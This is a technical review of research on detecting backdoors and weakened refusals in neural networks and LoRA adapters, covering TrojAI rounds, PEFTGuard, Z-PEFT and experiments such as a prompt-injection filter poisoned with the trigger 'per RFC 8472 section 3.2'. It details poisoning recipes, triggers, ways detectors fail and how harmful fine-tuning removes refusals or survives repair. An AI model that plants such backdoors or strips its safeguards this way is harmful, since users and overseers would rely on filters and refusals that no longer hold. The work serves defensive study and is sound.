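Weight analysis was about as good as trigger inversion in most of these rounds, and much faster. The weight statistics took about ten minutes for all the networks in one malware round. They took 34 hours for the February 2023 object detectors, largely because the team computed singular values for many large tensors. (For adapters, the QR shortcut avoids most of this cost.)

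However, weight analysis was less dependable than Purdue University's trigger inversion, which scored at least 0.90 in every round for which Reese and colleagues list a result, including the one where the linear classifier did no better than chance. They call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, though another team's scores with it ranged from 0.61 to 0.95.

Weight analysis is harder to compare with methods that read activations, because many of these need inputs that contain the trigger. One TrojAI team, at the research institute SRI, trained a classifier on the activations that triggered inputs produce in language networks. To use this on an unfamiliar network, someone would first have to find a likely trigger. A related experiment by the same team suggests how much running the network can help. They summarized either a network's weights or its gradients on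 triggered inputs, which indicate how each weight affects the output. Using gradients instead of weights raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.90 on the September 2022 image classifiers and from 0.67 to 0.91 on detectors of malicious PDFs. But gradients did little better than chance on the February 2023 object detectors (0.51), possibly because the inputs failed to activate the real triggers.

### When detectors failed

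NIST ran detectors built for each of three early image classification rounds on the other two. Some did well on their own round and poorly on the others, even though the task was the same. One team's detectors transferred better with each successive round. The February 2023 object detection round made transfer part of the competition by giving the hidden networks different triggers and training conditions from the labeled ones. The linear classifier dropped to 0.52 in that round.

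A linear classifier works only on the architecture it was trained on, because each coefficient corresponds to a particular weight. For a new architecture, someone has to train new networks and fit a new classifier. A 2022 round covered three language tasks and three architectures, so Huster and colleagues had only about 23 labeled networks for each of the nine combinations, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Adding networks from the released test set raised the average AUROC to 0.77. They estimate that the method generally needs about 50 labeled networks.

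**Large and deep networks.** Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones. The team that used weight statistics kept the dataset and trigger type the same and found that accuracy fell as networks grew. They think a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, which are harder to detect than the bigger changes a small network needs. But the drop may also be due to overfitting, since larger networks give the detector more measurements and it then needs more labeled examples, or to differences in the networks' designs.

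A network's depth alone is a poor predictor of how accurately detectors classify it. Averaged over the better detectors of all types, accuracy on PDF malware networks was 83% for those with seven layers and 90% for shallower ones, but accuracy on Android malware networks was 95% for those with five or more layers and 87% for shallower ones. The amount of spare capacity a network has after learning its main task may matter more, because a network with plenty to spare can store a backdoor without disturbing much else.

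TrojAI held two detection rounds for large language models. Four teams got perfect scores in April 2024, but that round had only 12 test models. The October 2024 round had 136, and no detector reached an AUROC of 0.6. Reese and colleagues say that the huge number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible."

For weight analysis, this goes further than the evidence. The number of possible inputs doesn't affect a method that uses no inputs. The two rounds also provided only 12 and 11 labeled models, while linear weight classification needs about 50. The low October scores show that nobody could find these backdoors with so few examples, but not whether a weight classifier could have found them with several hundred. The next section covers classifiers trained on hundreds of LoRA adapters, which are a better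 test of that.

### Backdoor or training recipe?

A classifier trained on two labeled groups will use any difference between them, whether or not it is related to the backdoor. In these competitions, the backdoored networks were trained on different data, including some deliberately wrong labels. The organizers also included them only if they passed an extra test showing that the trigger worked. If passing this test took longer training, the classifier could score well by detecting longer training.

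Training settings seem to affect detection accuracy a lot. In the August 2022 object detection round, the better detectors were right 94% of the time on networks trained for fewer than four passes through the data, but only 75% of the time on the others. They were right 85% of the time on networks trained at higher learning rates and 68% of the time on those trained at the very lowest. These averages include detectors of every type and don't prove that any of them detected the settings themselves, but they show that the same detector can be good or mediocre depending on choices unrelated to the trigger.

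A more direct test used networks that NIST had rejected. NIST accepted a backdoored network into the August 2023 question-answering round only if it scored above 0.75 for giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. Many networks that NIST trained on poisoned data fell short, mostly scoring between 0.1 and 0.4. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tested how well every team's detectors could tell these rejected networks from the round's clean ones. The median AUROC dropped by less than 0.05.

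If detectors do nearly as well when the backdoor mostly doesn't work, they are probably responding at least partly to traces of training on poisoned data, though they may also be able to find weak backdoors. In the same experiment on the April 2024 language models, however, the four detectors with perfect scores did worse on models with less reliable triggers, and one fell to about the level of guessing. Two of the methods with perfect scores in that round used trigger inversion or a similar search, which depends more on the backdoor working.

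Huster and colleagues have some evidence that their classifier learned to recognize more than a specific trigger. They trained 400 small networks from scratch on pictures of clothing, using either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. A classifier trained on one trigger and tested on the other had an AUROC between 0.83 and 1.00, provided the weights were sorted. But the same people had made all the networks in the same way, and the clean networks had never seen any trigger. The classifier may have learned to recognize backdoors, or it may only have learned to recognize networks whose training images included some with an odd pattern and the wrong label.

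TrojAI came closer to separating these possibilities by including "spurious" triggers, which appear in the data but don't have the attack's effect. In the August 2022 object detection round, these triggers did not noticeably affect the accuracy of the better detectors. That counts against the idea that detectors respond to any unusual pattern in the training data, at least for object detection.

I think a high score in these competitions shows that the detector can distinguish networks made by one poisoning process from networks made by one clean process. The backdoor probably accounts for much of the difference, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

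### What carries over to adapters

Adapters for the same base model don't have the ordering problem. They all start from the same weights, so row 500 of a given matrix belongs to the same unit in every adapter's ΔW. Once B and A are multiplied together, sorting is unnecessary and can make detection worse. On TrojAI's question-answering models, which had common starting points, sorting lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.81.

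ΔW is already the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base model's, so the checker also doesn't have to subtract a reference model. Reese and colleagues say that this subtraction made detection significantly easier when networks were fine-tuned from a single source, and that NIST trained networks from scratch whenever possible, partly to keep the competition hard. In this respect, a provider with a million adapters for one base model has an easier problem than most TrojAI teams had.

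Classifying adapters from their weights still requires labeled examples. A provider is unlikely to have 50 known backdoored adapters from real users, so it would have to make its own for each base model. This is practical, since NIST needed 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each of its simpler image networks, and a small adapter can take much less. Guessing what an attacker would do is harder. The provider has to choose triggers, responses, a share of poisoned data and training settings, and the February 2023 round shows the risk if an attacker's choices are different.

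The classifier's developer can at least keep it from learning to detect differences in how the adapters were trained instead of the backdoors. For each user in the training set, the developer could train one adapter on the user's normal data and another on the same data with a backdoor added, using the same settings and number of steps. A third adapter could be trained with the same trigger phrases but normal responses. If the classifier flags the third adapter about as often as the second, it has learned to detect unusual phrases in the training data, and users with unusual vocabularies will get most of the false alarms.

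## Training and testing a backdoor classifier for LoRA adapters

Developers build a backdoor classifier for adapters much as competitors built theirs for whole networks. They make harmless and backdoored adapters, measure the weight differences, fit a classifier, choose a threshold and test the classifier on adapters left out of training. Several teams have done this, and their results range from perfect scores to worse than guessing. The results vary mainly because some tests use adapters nearly identical to the training ones, while others change the trigger, the base model or the training method.

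### Making the labeled adapters

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, introduced a detector of that name along with PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters. Most of them are for Llama-2-7B. A typical set has 250 harmless and 250 backdoored adapters, each trained on a random sample of the same dataset. In the backdoored half, 5% of the training examples contain the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer. For AG News, a dataset of news items to sort by topic, that answer is always "World". There are four kinds of trigger:

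- a rare string such as "cf" or "mn", inserted at random
- a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie with friends
- an unusual sentence structure, which software imposes on the text
- biblical style, which a language model imposes on the text

Triggers based on sentence structure or style have no fixed words, so searching for suspicious strings wouldn't find them. PADBench also has two sets in which the trigger makes the model write toxic text. The trigger is the odd word "SolidGoldMagikarp" in the Alpaca set and a sentence that mentions Manchester United in the Hard set.

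PADBench adapters are not very typical of those in public use. Most have rank 256, which is 16 times the median in Kliukovkin's survey, and most change only the query and value matrices. The backdoors also vary a lot in strength. On AG News they work at least 93% of the time, but in one set for the Hard attack they work only 11%. Sun and colleagues kept weak backdoors on purpose, because an adapter that only sometimes writes toxic text is still a risk.

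Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a wider range of harmless adapters. For each base model, they trained 50 adapters on each of eight datasets, which cover instructions, school math, code, question answering and classification. Their 100 backdoored training adapters were less varied, with only two triggers.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained every adapter to filter out prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack an AI system with instructions of their own. To make a backdoor, Lelle put the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of malicious prompts (RFCs are internet standards documents) and labeled them harmless. In the first experiment, adding 10 of these to the 546 normal training examples had no effect. Adding 25 made the filter let through every malicious prompt that began with the trigger, but it still got 96%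 of ordinary test prompts right, so the usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

### Fitting a classifier and setting a threshold

PEFTGuard uses the full weight changes instead of summary statistics. It multiplies B by A and stacks the resulting query and value ΔWs from every layer. For Llama-2-7B, this makes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers per adapter. A layer of learned filters condenses the stack, and a small neural network then classifies the adapter as backdoored or clean. When Sun and colleagues replaced the filters with simple averaging, accuracy on a set of AG News adapters fell from 98% to 50%.

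Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues went to the other extreme and gave their classifier only 20 numbers per adapter. These are the largest singular value, Frobenius norm, concentration, entropy and entry kurtosis of each of the four attention updates in layer 21. Of the 500 labeled adapters for a base model, 400 serve to fit the classifier and 100 to choose the threshold:

1. Standardize each measurement by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts a norm and an entropy on the same scale.
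2. Fit a logistic regression.
3. Score the other 100 adapters. If all the backdoored ones score higher than all the harmless ones, put the threshold a quarter of the way up the gap. If the highest harmless score is 0.3 and the lowest backdoored score is 0.7, the threshold is 0.4.
4. If the scores overlap, pick the threshold at which recall exceeds the false positive rate by the most.

The rule for overlapping scores may not suit a provider. The rule ranks a threshold with 90% recall and 5% false positives (a difference of 85 points) above one with 80% recall and 1% false positives (79 points). When backdoors are rare, the stricter threshold could be much better.

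### Near-perfect scores on familiar adapters

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on 80% of each set of adapters and tested it on the other 20%. On Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for all eleven combinations of dataset and attack. It did about as well on six other base models, with a new classifier for each. Training on 100 adapters instead of 360 still gave 97% accuracy. For comparison, they tried an older method that runs the model on specially chosen inputs and classifies its internal response. Its accuracy on the Hard set was 51%.

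Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got perfect results on all three model families (Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), each with its own classifier and test set. But the test adapters differed from the training adapters only in their random seeds. The harmless ones came from four of the same eight datasets, and the backdoored ones had the same two triggers at the same poisoning rates, so the classifiers were not tested on new attacks or new harmless tasks.

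From the description of the experiments, LoRA seems to have changed only layer 21, the layer the classifier uses. This may also have made the task easy, because the entire backdoor would have had to fit into the four matrices being measured. Most public adapters, by contrast, change every layer.

An earlier version of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reported a weaker result of 97% accuracy with under 2% false positives, on Llama 3.2 only. According to Pitzalis and colleagues, that version combined the four attention updates and computed five statistics from the combination, while the later one keeps the updates separate. The difference matters because the five-statistic version did very badly when they tested it on PADBench, and the later 20-number version hasn't been tested there.

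### Unfamiliar attacks

A detector's threshold can fail on a new attack even when its scores still tend to rank backdoored adapters above harmless ones. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one AG News attack at a time and tested it on each of the others. In six of the twelve combinations, accuracy was exactly 50%, although the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.85. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, two harmless adapters score 0.01 and 0.02, and two backdoored ones score 0.05 and 0.10. The detector ranks them perfectly but flags none of them, so its accuracy is 50%. A defender could adjust the threshold using labeled examples of the new attack, but won't have any if the attack is unknown.

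Training on several attacks helps a detector recognize one it hasn't seen. Pitzalis and colleagues' detector, Z-PEFT, is a logistic regression on their head-by-head statistics. They trained it on three of the AG News attacks and tested it on the fourth. The table shows the AUROC of Z-PEFT, PEFTGuard and the five-statistic detector on each held-out attack in this experiment. The last column is from Sun and colleagues' version of the test, in which they trained PEFTGuard in a more elaborate way.

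| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard (24-hour limit) | Five statistics | PEFTGuard (elaborate training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 | 0.922 |
| Rare string | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 | 0.946 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 | 0.993 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 | 0.989 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 | 0.963 |

Pitzalis and colleagues conclude that Z-PEFT is the best of the three detectors, but the last column makes this less certain. They stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, or almost three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues trained it with contrastive learning, which teaches the network to give similar internal representations to adapters with the same label, and then averaged the weights of three trained classifiers. Their PEFTGuard did slightly better than Z-PEFT on average, and its accuracy on the held-out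 attacks was 90% to 95%. The test adapters may not have been the same, so the difference between 0.943 and 0.963 means little. Z-PEFT also needs far less compute to train.

The elaborate training can also fail. Sun and colleagues tried seven variants with the sentence-structure attack held out, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 91%. The three variants trained on only two attacks all scored below 60%. A defender can't choose among variants by testing them on an attack that isn't yet known.

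Z-PEFT's accuracy figures need more caution than its AUROCs. They range from 89% to 97% on the held-out AG News attacks, but Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set. If there are 20, the detector flags the 20 adapters with the highest scores. This avoids the problem that gave PEFTGuard an accuracy of 50%, but nobody screening real adapters knows that number, and Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that the figures don't represent accuracy in deployment. This method can also give a useless detector a passable accuracy. The five-statistic detector had an accuracy of 66% on the sentence-structure attack while ranking adapters slightly worse than chance, which can happen when a test set has many more adapters of one class than the other.

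Z-PEFT did much worse on the Alpaca attack, with an AUROC of only 0.635 after training on a mixture of the other datasets, attacks and adapter types. Pitzalis and colleagues attribute this to the attack's distinct style. But the attack's trigger is a single rare word, and the same detector scored 0.941 on AG News when the rare-string attack was the one left out of training.

A difference in the harmless adapters may explain part of the gap. All four AG News attacks share the same 250 harmless adapters, so holding out one attack changes only the backdoored half of the test. The Alpaca set has its own harmless adapters, so both halves were probably new to the detector. If this is the reason, the AG News results are weak evidence of how often the detector raises false alarms on unfamiliar harmless adapters.

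### Why a 97% detector scored near chance

The five-statistic detector did poorly even when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, so a failure to recognize new attacks doesn't fully explain its poor results. Its AUROC was 0.45 for rare strings, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for biblical style. Z-PEFT scored at least 0.998 on these three attacks, so the weights contained information that the five statistics didn't capture.

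The most likely explanation is the location of the change. PADBench adapters spread their changes over all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, but the detector reads only one. It also combines that layer's attention updates before measuring them, so the other updates can mask a small change in a few heads of one matrix. In the original benchmark, the whole adapter may have been in layer 21.

The choice of statistics also depends on the harmless adapters. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their measurements one at a time, norms were weak, with average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.61. The best measurement was concentration for Qwen (0.83), entropy for Gemma (0.82) and kurtosis for Llama (0.98). Lelle found almost the reverse on another Qwen model, where norms separated the two groups almost perfectly and measures of concentration were close to chance.

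These results don't necessarily conflict. Lelle's harmless adapters all learned the same task from the same 546 examples, so their norms barely differed, and an increase of 1% or 2% was visible. Those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from eight very different datasets, which probably changed the norms far more than a backdoor did. A provider's users will differ even more than eight datasets do, so the small increase Lelle measured would be hard to find among their adapters.

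Lelle's adapters also changed the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately after the attention block. The backdoor enlarged these updates by about 2% to 3%, compared with about 1% for the attention updates. To find out which matrices the backdoor needed, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter and replaced the output of one type of matrix, in four neighboring layers at a time, with the output from a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing that of the value matrix never brought the rate below 47%. Lelle tested only one pair of adapters this way, but the result is a reason to worry about detectors that use only attention matrices, as the other three in this section do.

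### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

Pitzalis and colleagues also held out one LoRA variant at a time. Z-PEFT scored at least 0.992 on ordinary LoRA, DoRA, LoRA+ and QLoRA, but only 0.263 on AdaLoRA. Reporting only the average over the five variants, 0.85, would have hidden the low score on AdaLoRA.

A detector with no information would score about 0.5. Z-PEFT scored 0.263, so it did detect a difference between the two groups, but it tended to give harmless adapters higher backdoor scores than backdoored ones. The most extreme reversal was PEFTGuard's. After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, it scored 0.000 on AdaLoRA, ranking every backdoored adapter below every harmless one.

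Reversing the scores would turn 0.263 into 0.737 and 0.000 into 1.000. But discovering that the scores were backward would require labeled AdaLoRA adapters, and it would be better to train on those. Both detectors classified AdaLoRA adapters perfectly when the training set included some. Without labeled examples of an unfamiliar variant, it makes sense to refuse to score it.

Pitzalis and colleagues think AdaLoRA adapters have a different spectrum because their ranks change during training. Low rank can't be the whole explanation, because the LoRA+ adapters in PADBench also have rank 8, and Z-PEFT ranked them perfectly. The AdaLoRA backdoors work only 11% of the time, so a detector that identifies all of them is probably detecting traces of poisoned training data more than a working backdoor. The same seems to have happened with the networks that NIST rejected.

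Methods that run the model can also get the direction wrong. Lelle tried STRIP, a published test that adds unrelated text to a prompt containing the trigger and measures how much the answers vary. STRIP treats less variation as more suspicious, on the assumption that a backdoor fixes the answer. In a small trial with three clean and three poisoned adapters, the answers from every poisoned adapter varied more than those from any clean one, so the AUROC was 0.

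### When the seed matters more than the backdoor

Lelle tested a single statistic on several sizes of adapter and base model. For each changed matrix, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of ΔW by the square root of the number of entries, so that large and small matrices are comparable. The score is the standard deviation of these values over the whole adapter, so it is high when some matrices change much more than others. The table gives the range of scores in units of 0.0001.

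| Base model and rank | Harmless | Backdoored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 0.775–0.813 (3 adapters) | 0.829–0.855 (3) | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 1.024–1.052 (4) | 1.062–1.119 (30) | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 1.255–1.281 (3) | 1.304–1.343 (3) | 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 0.578–0.632 (4) | 0.573–0.642 (19) | 0.65 |

On the smaller model, the statistic separates backdoored from harmless adapters at all three ranks, but no single threshold works for every rank. A threshold of 1.052, which is perfect at rank 16, misses every backdoor at rank 8 and flags every harmless adapter at rank 32. The checker can easily fix this by reading the rank from the configuration file and using a separate threshold for each rank.

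A statistic can perfectly separate groups this small by luck. One unrelated to the backdoor would score all three backdoored adapters above all three harmless ones 1 time in 20. Luck is unlikely for the smaller Qwen model, though, because Lelle had already picked the statistic at rank 16 and it then separated the groups at both rank 8 and rank 32, which would happen by luck about once in 400 tries.

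The results for Llama 3.2 1B are weaker evidence. The original statistic failed there (0.56), but four others, including the average norm, reached 1.00. Lelle had 19 candidate statistics and, again, three adapters of each kind. If separation in either direction counts, a useless statistic has a 1 in 10 chance of a perfect result, so on average about two of the 19 would look perfect even if none worked.

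On Qwen 7B, no statistic in the same family exceeded 0.70. This is partly because some of the 19 backdoored adapters barely had a backdoor. Those trained with three poisoned examples let only 6% of triggered prompts through. But those trained with 15 had backdoors that worked 96% of the time, and their average score was still the same as the clean adapters' average, 0.613.

The random seed affected the scores more than poisoning did. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 0.573 and 0.600 regardless of how many poisoned examples they had, and those trained with seed 42 scored between 0.623 and 0.642. A backdoored adapter with seed 1 therefore scored lower than a clean one with seed 42. The average shift from poisoning was about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but only a quarter of that standard deviation on the 7B model. More clean adapters would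 give a better estimate of this variation but wouldn't reduce it.

A provider that trains its own adapters might reduce this variation by starting every user's adapter from the same random A matrix, but someone screening uploaded adapters doesn't have this option. Lelle didn't test the idea. It might remove only part of the variation, because the seed in these experiments also controlled the order of the training examples and which ones to poison.

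### Why a behavioral test transferred better

Lelle also built a detector that runs the model. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of malicious prompts and measures the share of prompts that get through the filter. The score is the highest share for any phrase minus the average across all phrases. For one adapter, 53% of the prompts got through with the best phrase and 9% on average, so the score was 0.44. On the 1.5B model, a threshold of 0.025 caught all 30 backdoored adapters and flagged none of the four clean ones.

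The same threshold worked on the other two base models. On Qwen 7B, the clean adapter scored 0.016 and the lowest-scoring backdoored adapter scored 0.382. On Llama 1B, the corresponding scores were 0.012 and 0.168. Each test had only one clean adapter, but the margins were large. It makes sense that the threshold carried over, because the score is a share of prompts, which means the same thing for any base model, while the normal size of a weight change depends on the model and how it was trained.

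However, the detector needs a test phrase that resembles the trigger. The match doesn't have to be exact, since the backdoor in the 1.5B model reacted to almost any mention of an RFC. Without RFC phrases, the detector missed 5 of the 30 backdoored adapters. Lelle then trained new adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When the test phrases included nothing similar, the three backdoored adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one scored 0.029.

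It is also hard to predict which phrases will count as similar. Given the same RFC trigger, Llama 1B learned to react to the opening "per" instead of "RFC". The meaningless phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" then got 85% to 90% of malicious prompts past two of the backdoored filters.

The behavioral test also depends on knowing what the adapter is for. A wrong answer is easy to recognize when a filter has only two possible outputs, but a personal adapter writes free text, and the checker may not know what its user would consider normal. Lelle's results therefore favor behavioral testing for adapters with a narrow, known task, but they don't show that 21 phrases would be enough for a chatbot.

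### Designing a more convincing test

A random split of the labeled adapters tests a detector only on adapters like those it was trained on. To estimate how well it would catch an unfamiliar backdoor, a developer should leave every adapter with a particular attack out of training, set the threshold on the remaining adapters, and report recall and false positives at that threshold. Reporting AUROC as well shows whether a failure came from the ranking or the threshold. Results for each held-out attack are more useful than an average, since an attacker can choose the attack that the detector handles worst.

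The test should also hold out whole tasks from training, including their harmless adapters. Otherwise, as with the AG News attacks, a detector can do well partly because it was trained on examples of how that task normally changes the weights. For personal adapters, this means splitting by user, so that all adapters trained on one person's data, even at different times, are in the same set.

Each seed should appear in both the harmless and the backdoored group, and some seeds should be used only for testing. Before looking for backdoors, a developer can train about 20 harmless adapters on identical data with different seeds and see how much the scores vary. If the variation is as large as the shift caused by poisoning, as on Qwen 7B, the detector won't work at any useful threshold.

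How much to vary the training recipe depends on who trains the adapters. A provider with a fixed recipe can test on that recipe alone and repeat the test when the recipe changes. A public repository has to hold out ranks, LoRA variants, optimizers and training lengths in turn and test on each. Adding variety to the training set doesn't always help. Z-PEFT scored 0.9999 at rank 256 when Pitzalis and colleagues trained it only on the Hard attack at other ranks, but 0.887 when they trained it on the full mixture of attacks and datasets.

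The harmless adapters need the most work. In all four studies, they come from standard datasets or from the same task without the poison, and none were chosen because they might look like backdoors. For Lelle's filter, one such adapter could learn 25 legitimate exceptions, such as letting through suspicious-looking prompts that mention an approved security exercise. If its norms rise as much as a poisoned adapter's, the statistic measures how hard exceptions are to learn rather than whether the adapter has a backdoor.

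Personal adapters make this a practical problem because many users will want shortcuts that work exactly like triggers. Someone might train an assistant to answer "standup" with a three-line summary of yesterday's work, or to switch to Portuguese whenever a message mentions their grandmother. In the weights, such a shortcut may be very similar to a backdoor that answers "cf" with "HACKED". The differences are that the user asked for the shortcut and that its response is harmless, but a classifier trained on ordinary harmless adapters has seen no examples that would teach it either difference. A test set for personal adapters should include several hundred of these shortcuts, and evaluators should report the false positive rate on them separately.

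## Looking for weakened refusals and harmful specialization

Most unsafe drift in a personal adapter would have no trigger. An adapter trained on a crime novelist's drafts might start answering questions about poisons that the base model refuses, and one trained on a fraudster's emails will write fraudulent emails whenever someone asks. Behavioral tests work better here than for backdoors because the tester knows what to ask. A weight-only screen could still be useful if it takes much less compute, or if a behavioral test would require generating illegal content. But ΔW would have to contain a sign of lost refusals or harmful content that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce.

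### An overlap score for refusals

Two findings from 2024, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) review in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, suggest where to look. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the user has no such intention. Arditi and colleagues linked refusal to a single direction in the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. To find such a direction, researchers typically average a model's activations on harmful requests, subtract the average on harmless ones and scale the result to length one. Call this direction r. A checker could then measure how much of an adapter's change lies along it:

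overlap = ‖rᵀΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖_F

The score is 1 if everything the adapter adds to the layer's output lies along r, and 0 if nothing does. For the matrix with rows (6, −4) and (8, 3), the direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 10/11.18 = 0.89 and (−0.8, 0.6) scores 5/11.18 = 0.45. The squared scores of d perpendicular directions add to 1, so a random direction scores about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d = 4,096. A score of 0.1 means 1% of the update's squared size lies along r, about 41 times the share expected by chance.

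This illustration has not been validated as a test. The formula only suits matrices that write to the residual stream, which are the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix. The query, key and value matrices read from the stream, so for them ‖ΔWr‖ would measure how much the adapter changes the layer's response to r. Neither version shows whether the adapter weakens or strengthens refusals, because ΔW and −ΔW have the same score. Chance may also be the wrong baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning and refusal both change how a model begins its answers, so harmless adapters could easily score above 0.016.

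A low score wouldn't be reassuring either, because an adapter can stop refusals without writing along r. After Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples, the models refused almost nothing. A simple classifier trained on the original models' activations could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones (AUROC between 0.75 and 0.995). On Llama 3.1 8B, writing the original refusal direction back into the damaged layers restored few refusals, so losing that direction wasn't the only damage.

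The direction may also move. *RefusalGuard* (2026) lists this as one way that fine-tuning could weaken safety. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured a similar change in directions related to harmfulness, which harmful fine-tuning turned by 54.4 degrees on average. A turn of that size gives a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original direction.

A checker also can't rely on always inspecting the same layers. Lee and colleagues found how deep in Llama they had to restore the original activations to bring refusals back. They then froze every layer up to that depth, the first 18 of 32, and repeated the harmful training. Refusals still fell from over 90% to at most 1%, this time entirely because of changes in the upper layers. A check limited to the first 18 layers, where refusal had seemed to happen, would have found no change.

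Paul compared directions in weights and activations more directly. The adapters' left singular vectors barely aligned with the activation directions that separated two training objectives, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.098. However, Paul's adapters changed only query and value matrices, whose outputs use different coordinates from the residual stream, so the similarity would probably have been low even if the two kinds of direction were related.

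### Is there a safety subspace?

Several methods look for a group of directions in the weights called a safety subspace. Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) subtracts a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and uses the difference to define the subspace. It then projects new adapters onto this subspace, discarding whatever lies outside. Other methods start from the weight change caused by training only on safe answers. If such a subspace were specific to safety, a checker could flag adapters that change the weights unusually much within it.

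In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a distinct safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They fine-tuned the models on either math problems or harmful answers, then measured what share of each update's squared size fell inside the candidate subspace. (For a single direction, this share is the square of the overlap score.) The share was about the same for harmful and math updates, and a random subspace of the same size captured just as much of both. A screen based on this measurement would therefore do no better than chance at telling harmful updates from math updates.

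Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples and removed the candidate subspace from the updates. The models became less harmful, but no faster than when the researchers removed random directions, and they lost more of their math ability. Another test compared the strongest directions of different updates in pairs. The directions from harmful training overlapped most with those from math training, and less with those from the safety training it was undoing. The researchers conclude that these are simply directions in which any change has a large effect on behavior.

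This is good evidence against screening adapters with the strongest directions of safety training, but weaker evidence against screening them with a narrow refusal direction. The smallest subspace they tested contained 1% of the available directions, or about 40 for a matrix with 4,096 rows. A small extra change along one of those could be too small to notice in the total. They also found that harmful prompts and math prompts produce activations with largely the same strongest directions, yet Lee and colleagues' classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts in the original Llama with an AUROC of about 0.96. These results are compatible because one direction can separate two groups of prompts while accounting for very little of the activations.

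There is also some evidence that the directions matter for repairing a model. Lee and colleagues applied a projection like Safe LoRA's to harmful adapters and compared it with shrinking the updates by the same amount. The projection restored more refusals than shrinking did after ordinary harmful training, but did no better when an attacker had designed the update to survive repair.

An even simpler repair deletes the two strongest components of each matrix's update. After brief harmful training on the attention matrices, it brought refusals back to between 76% and 100% on four models. It worked much less well on Llama after longer training. For adapters trained on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, deleting just enough components to restore refusals kept 28% of the training's benefit by one measure of answer quality and 98% by another. If the first measure matters more to the user,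 the repair could remove most of the personalization.

### Predicting lost refusals from the weights

Lee and colleagues also tested whether an adapter's spectrum could predict that the two-component repair would fail. They scored each adapter by roughly what fraction of its available components the update used, and used 75 harmless adapters to set a threshold that would flag 5% of them. It flagged only 3 of the 14 failures. Although the test was designed to predict failed repairs rather than lost refusals, all 14 adapters were harmful, and 10 of the 11 it missed came from ordinary training with no attempt at evasion. A typical harmful adapter scored just under 0.3, while harmless ones scored as high as 0.55.

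Paul's results look much better at first. The harmful adapters were trained on preference data with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. They answered an average of 27% of 330 harmful requests, compared with 11% for harmless adapters. A classifier using only weight measurements separated the harmful adapters from the harmless ones perfectly. Across 24 adapters, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of harmful requests each adapter answered.

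But the harmless adapters were trained by supervised fine-tuning on good answers, while all the altered ones in this comparison were trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The classifier may just have detected DPO. It gave scores near 0.001 to the harmless adapters and near 0.999 to all the others, including six that had learned to prefer unhelpful answers and answered only 15% of the harmful requests. The comparison lacks an adapter trained by DPO on the original, unswapped preferences, so we can't tell whether the classifier would flag every adapter trained on a user's ratings.

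The comparison between the two kinds of swapped preferences avoids this problem, since both used DPO. The classifier also distinguished these perfectly, but its test set had only five adapters. All the DPO adapters had the same random seed, and those of each kind apparently used the same 200 examples and differed mainly in training length. The result shows that two particular datasets changed the weights in different ways, but it doesn't establish that harmful preferences have a recognizable signature.

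In an earlier pilot, Paul found that the average norm and spectrum measurements were within 4% of the harmless average after 600 training steps, when behavior had changed the most. Only the pattern across layers still distinguished the adapters. A screen that averages its measurements over the whole adapter could therefore pass the most harmful ones.

If the provider has the training data, it may be a better guide than the weights. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) took 100 ordinary examples and rewrote each prompt in four ways that made the model increasingly likely to refuse, while keeping the same harmless answer. Before training, the model refused 6% of the mildest rewrites and 88% of the strongest. Its harm score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after training on the original prompts. Training on the four sets of rewrites instead raised it to 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. So a provider could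 run the base model on a user's training prompts and count how many it refuses. This check might flag a nurse's questions about overdoses, and it would be right to, because training on the answers would teach the model to stop refusing such questions.

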